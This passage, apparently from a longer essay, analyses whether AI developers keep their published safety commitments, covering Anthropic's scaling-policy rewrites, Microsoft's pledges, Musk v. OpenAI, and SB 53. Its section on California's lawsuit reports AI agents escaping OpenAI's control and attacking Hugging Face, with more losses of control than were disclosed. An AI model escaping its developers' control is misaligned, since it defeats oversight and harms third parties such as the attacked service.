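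Anthropic had also changed its mind about models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Under its 2023 rules, a model that reached a certain level of this ability would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, reaching that level triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this level was less dangerous than it had thought. Companies should revise their rules as they learn, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a revision reflects new knowledge or is an excuse, especially when so many revisions make the rules easier to satisfy.

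### What the 2026 policy requires before a pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy ended the general commitment to pause. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

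The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations. It still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
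- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These rules leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. None of the rules would require Anthropic to wait in that case. *Core Views* had ruled out building very advanced AI if safety proved impossible, and it made no exception for careless rivals.

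Some checks remain. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both explicitly approve the risk report if the company wants to go ahead largely because other developers' systems are already dangerous. Anthropic also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the list doesn't cover. Even without the rule, it stopped some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after incidents of its own.

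An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the author accepted that people had easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. They had contrasted it with any vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities, and had encouraged him to hold the company to it.

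Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers outside the company thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The employee is right about the text, but the commenter has good reason to feel misled, because staff who describe a policy as binding are also making promises on the company's behalf. A pledge to pause is useful mainly when competitors are racing ahead, since a company gives up much less by pausing at other times. Anthropic removed its pledge because of competition, which showed that the pledge had always been conditional.

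The promise of outside evaluation has been better kept. The Alignment Research Center had tested Claude by the time Microsoft wrote the Blueprint, and METR had staff inside Anthropic for weeks in 2026. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish criticism of the report and its redactions, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on it.

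### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met one of its policy's most serious thresholds, the one for AI that automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up. The disclosure appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public.

Anthropic defined two ways to meet it. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

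Doubling the rate of progress is a stricter test than it sounds, because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years are worth 9 × 9 = 81, so to double its rate of progress the company would have to achieve an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

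*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third version, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than its current models' performance. The day before that announcement, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

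A threshold based on expectations is sensible, because the research behind a jump in ability is finished before the jump appears in test scores. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, and it has not said how much acceleration it expects or when. Even the past acceleration is close to the threshold. In August Anthropic put it at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted report implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

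Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards for models that dramatically sped up AI progress, and required the company to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic rewrote the policy and met the new version of this threshold less than nine months later. The measures it now plans are useful, but none is a pause. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including misconduct by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic checks of its models' behavior.

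The commitments to delay probably don't apply either. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross this same threshold, and Anthropic based its determination on a trend without naming any model that had crossed it. Even if Anthropic had such a model, the commitments would apply only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors were safe. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public had to learn about the determination from a document for investors.

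### Anthropic's wish not to speed up AI

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It still withholds such research, and it gave much the same reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation in October 2022 from which he concluded that Dario Amodei meant to build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. The first two generations of Claude were consistent with that plan. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its rivals on most of the common benchmarks.

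Employees replied that Anthropic had never made such a commitment, and some said it had described its priorities at the time. The written record supports them, since *Core Views* contains no promise about releases, but nobody outside the company can check what Amodei said in private. The essay does give the late release of the first Claude as an example of Anthropic's caution, so it isn't surprising that readers expected similar caution with later releases.

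Whatever Anthropic promised, its stated wish in 2023 not to advance AI is hard to reconcile with what it does now. METR found that the company had roughly doubled its own pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with AI systems improving AI systems, and as a warning that the business would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Anthropic argues in its policy that it can do safety research and influence the rest of the industry only by staying near the front. That may justify the change, but the 2023 sentence still doesn't describe the company well today.

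### Microsoft's promises

Microsoft committed to applying the federal AI Risk Management Framework to all its AI services. In its first transparency report, published in May 2024, it described its work under the framework's four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. No outsider has confirmed that the work reached every service, and Microsoft had not offered to let anyone check. It also published reports in 2025 and 2026, so it has kept its promise to publish one every year.

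Microsoft promised that independent red teams would test every high-risk system. In January 2025 its red team published lessons from testing more than 100 products that used generative AI. But Microsoft decides which systems are high-risk, and without a full list of them nobody can tell whether the team tested them all.

Microsoft's support for licences is hard to judge because the company never said what it would do to bring them about. It has not publicly withdrawn that support, but its lobbyists worked for a ban on state regulation in 2025, and Nadella's proposals in 2026 relied on engineering and industry standards.

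Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a joint safety board would review powerful new models before the public used them. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

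The tests took place before the Blueprint, so they didn't break any promise in it. But Microsoft skipped its own safety procedure and was able to keep this from the public for about a year and a half, until Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told a reporter. A promise of internal review is much more useful if outsiders can check whether the review happened.

### Why a blog post is not a contract

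A contract is normally an exchange in which each side gives or promises something to the other, and someone who reads a company's blog gives the company nothing. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if a person reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but the promise has to be clear. Most of the statements in the four texts would not be clear enough, since words like "we think it's important" don't commit anyone to do anything.

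Anthropic's pledge to pause was much clearer. An engineer who turned down a higher salary elsewhere because of it could argue that the company's change of policy had cost her money, but Anthropic would point to the passages in which it reserved the right to revise the policy. A court would probably side with Anthropic, unless the company had put the pledge in her employment contract.

Consumer protection law can reach further than contract law because it covers deception even without a contract. In 2014 the messaging company Snapchat settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission over its claim that messages disappeared forever, when recipients had several easy ways to save them. A company faces the most legal risk when it makes a factual claim about what it is already doing. If it announces a sincere plan and later drops it, it may not have deceived anyone. OpenAI's statement that it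 had a cap on returns was accurate in 2023, so removing the cap later doesn't make it false.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices without showing that any particular person lost money, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. This could be an obstacle for the campaign groups that filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, asking for court orders instead of damages.

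The law protects investors from companies' false statements better than it protects the public. Anyone who buys shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood. Anthropic therefore had a stronger legal reason to be accurate about its research threshold in November 2026 than in any earlier blog post.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the best-known attempt to hold OpenAI to its founding promises. He had given the company $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and another leader of turning it into a money-making business without his knowledge. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) reported that his main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust is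 a more promising basis for a lawsuit than a blog post, because people who accept money for a charitable purpose can have a legal duty to use it for that purpose.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken that duty. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

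OpenAI won the case but can't fairly claim that the jury approved of its restructuring. The result is also discouraging for other donors, because a company can move away from its original purpose in many small steps over several years, and a donor who waits to be sure may miss the deadline.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated safety terms with OpenAI in 2025, sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". The case is mainly about the attack on Hugging Face and relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares.

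The accusation of deception concerns facts, so it avoids the usual weakness of a complaint about broken promises. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

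OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faced, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true, and it would help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed those precautions. The gap between 27 and 80 might have an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of an incident. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

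California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person who received a misleading statement. If a million people received one, the penalties would total $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices and remove the public danger. Those orders could matter most, because a judge could then punish OpenAI for testing models without the required precautions.

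### Laws that bind companies to their own policies

California's SB 53 comes closest to making published safety promises enforceable. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

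GovAI notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is a good argument for having made the promises, even if a company later weakened its own. Legislators could see that some developers were already willing to write down thresholds and safeguards, and required others to do the same.

SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its framework says. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so this law would also have allowed Anthropic to replace its pledge to pause. A company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

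California's SB 53 doesn't necessarily cover the best-known promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and says it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If Anthropic broke a rule that appears only in the voluntary policy, California might have to show that the company had misled people about it.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also has the weakness that Microsoft predicted, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, according to Sam McCandlish. California still requires a company that has trained one larger model to publish a framework, but a new developer could use the same efficient methods to build an equally capable model without having to publish one.
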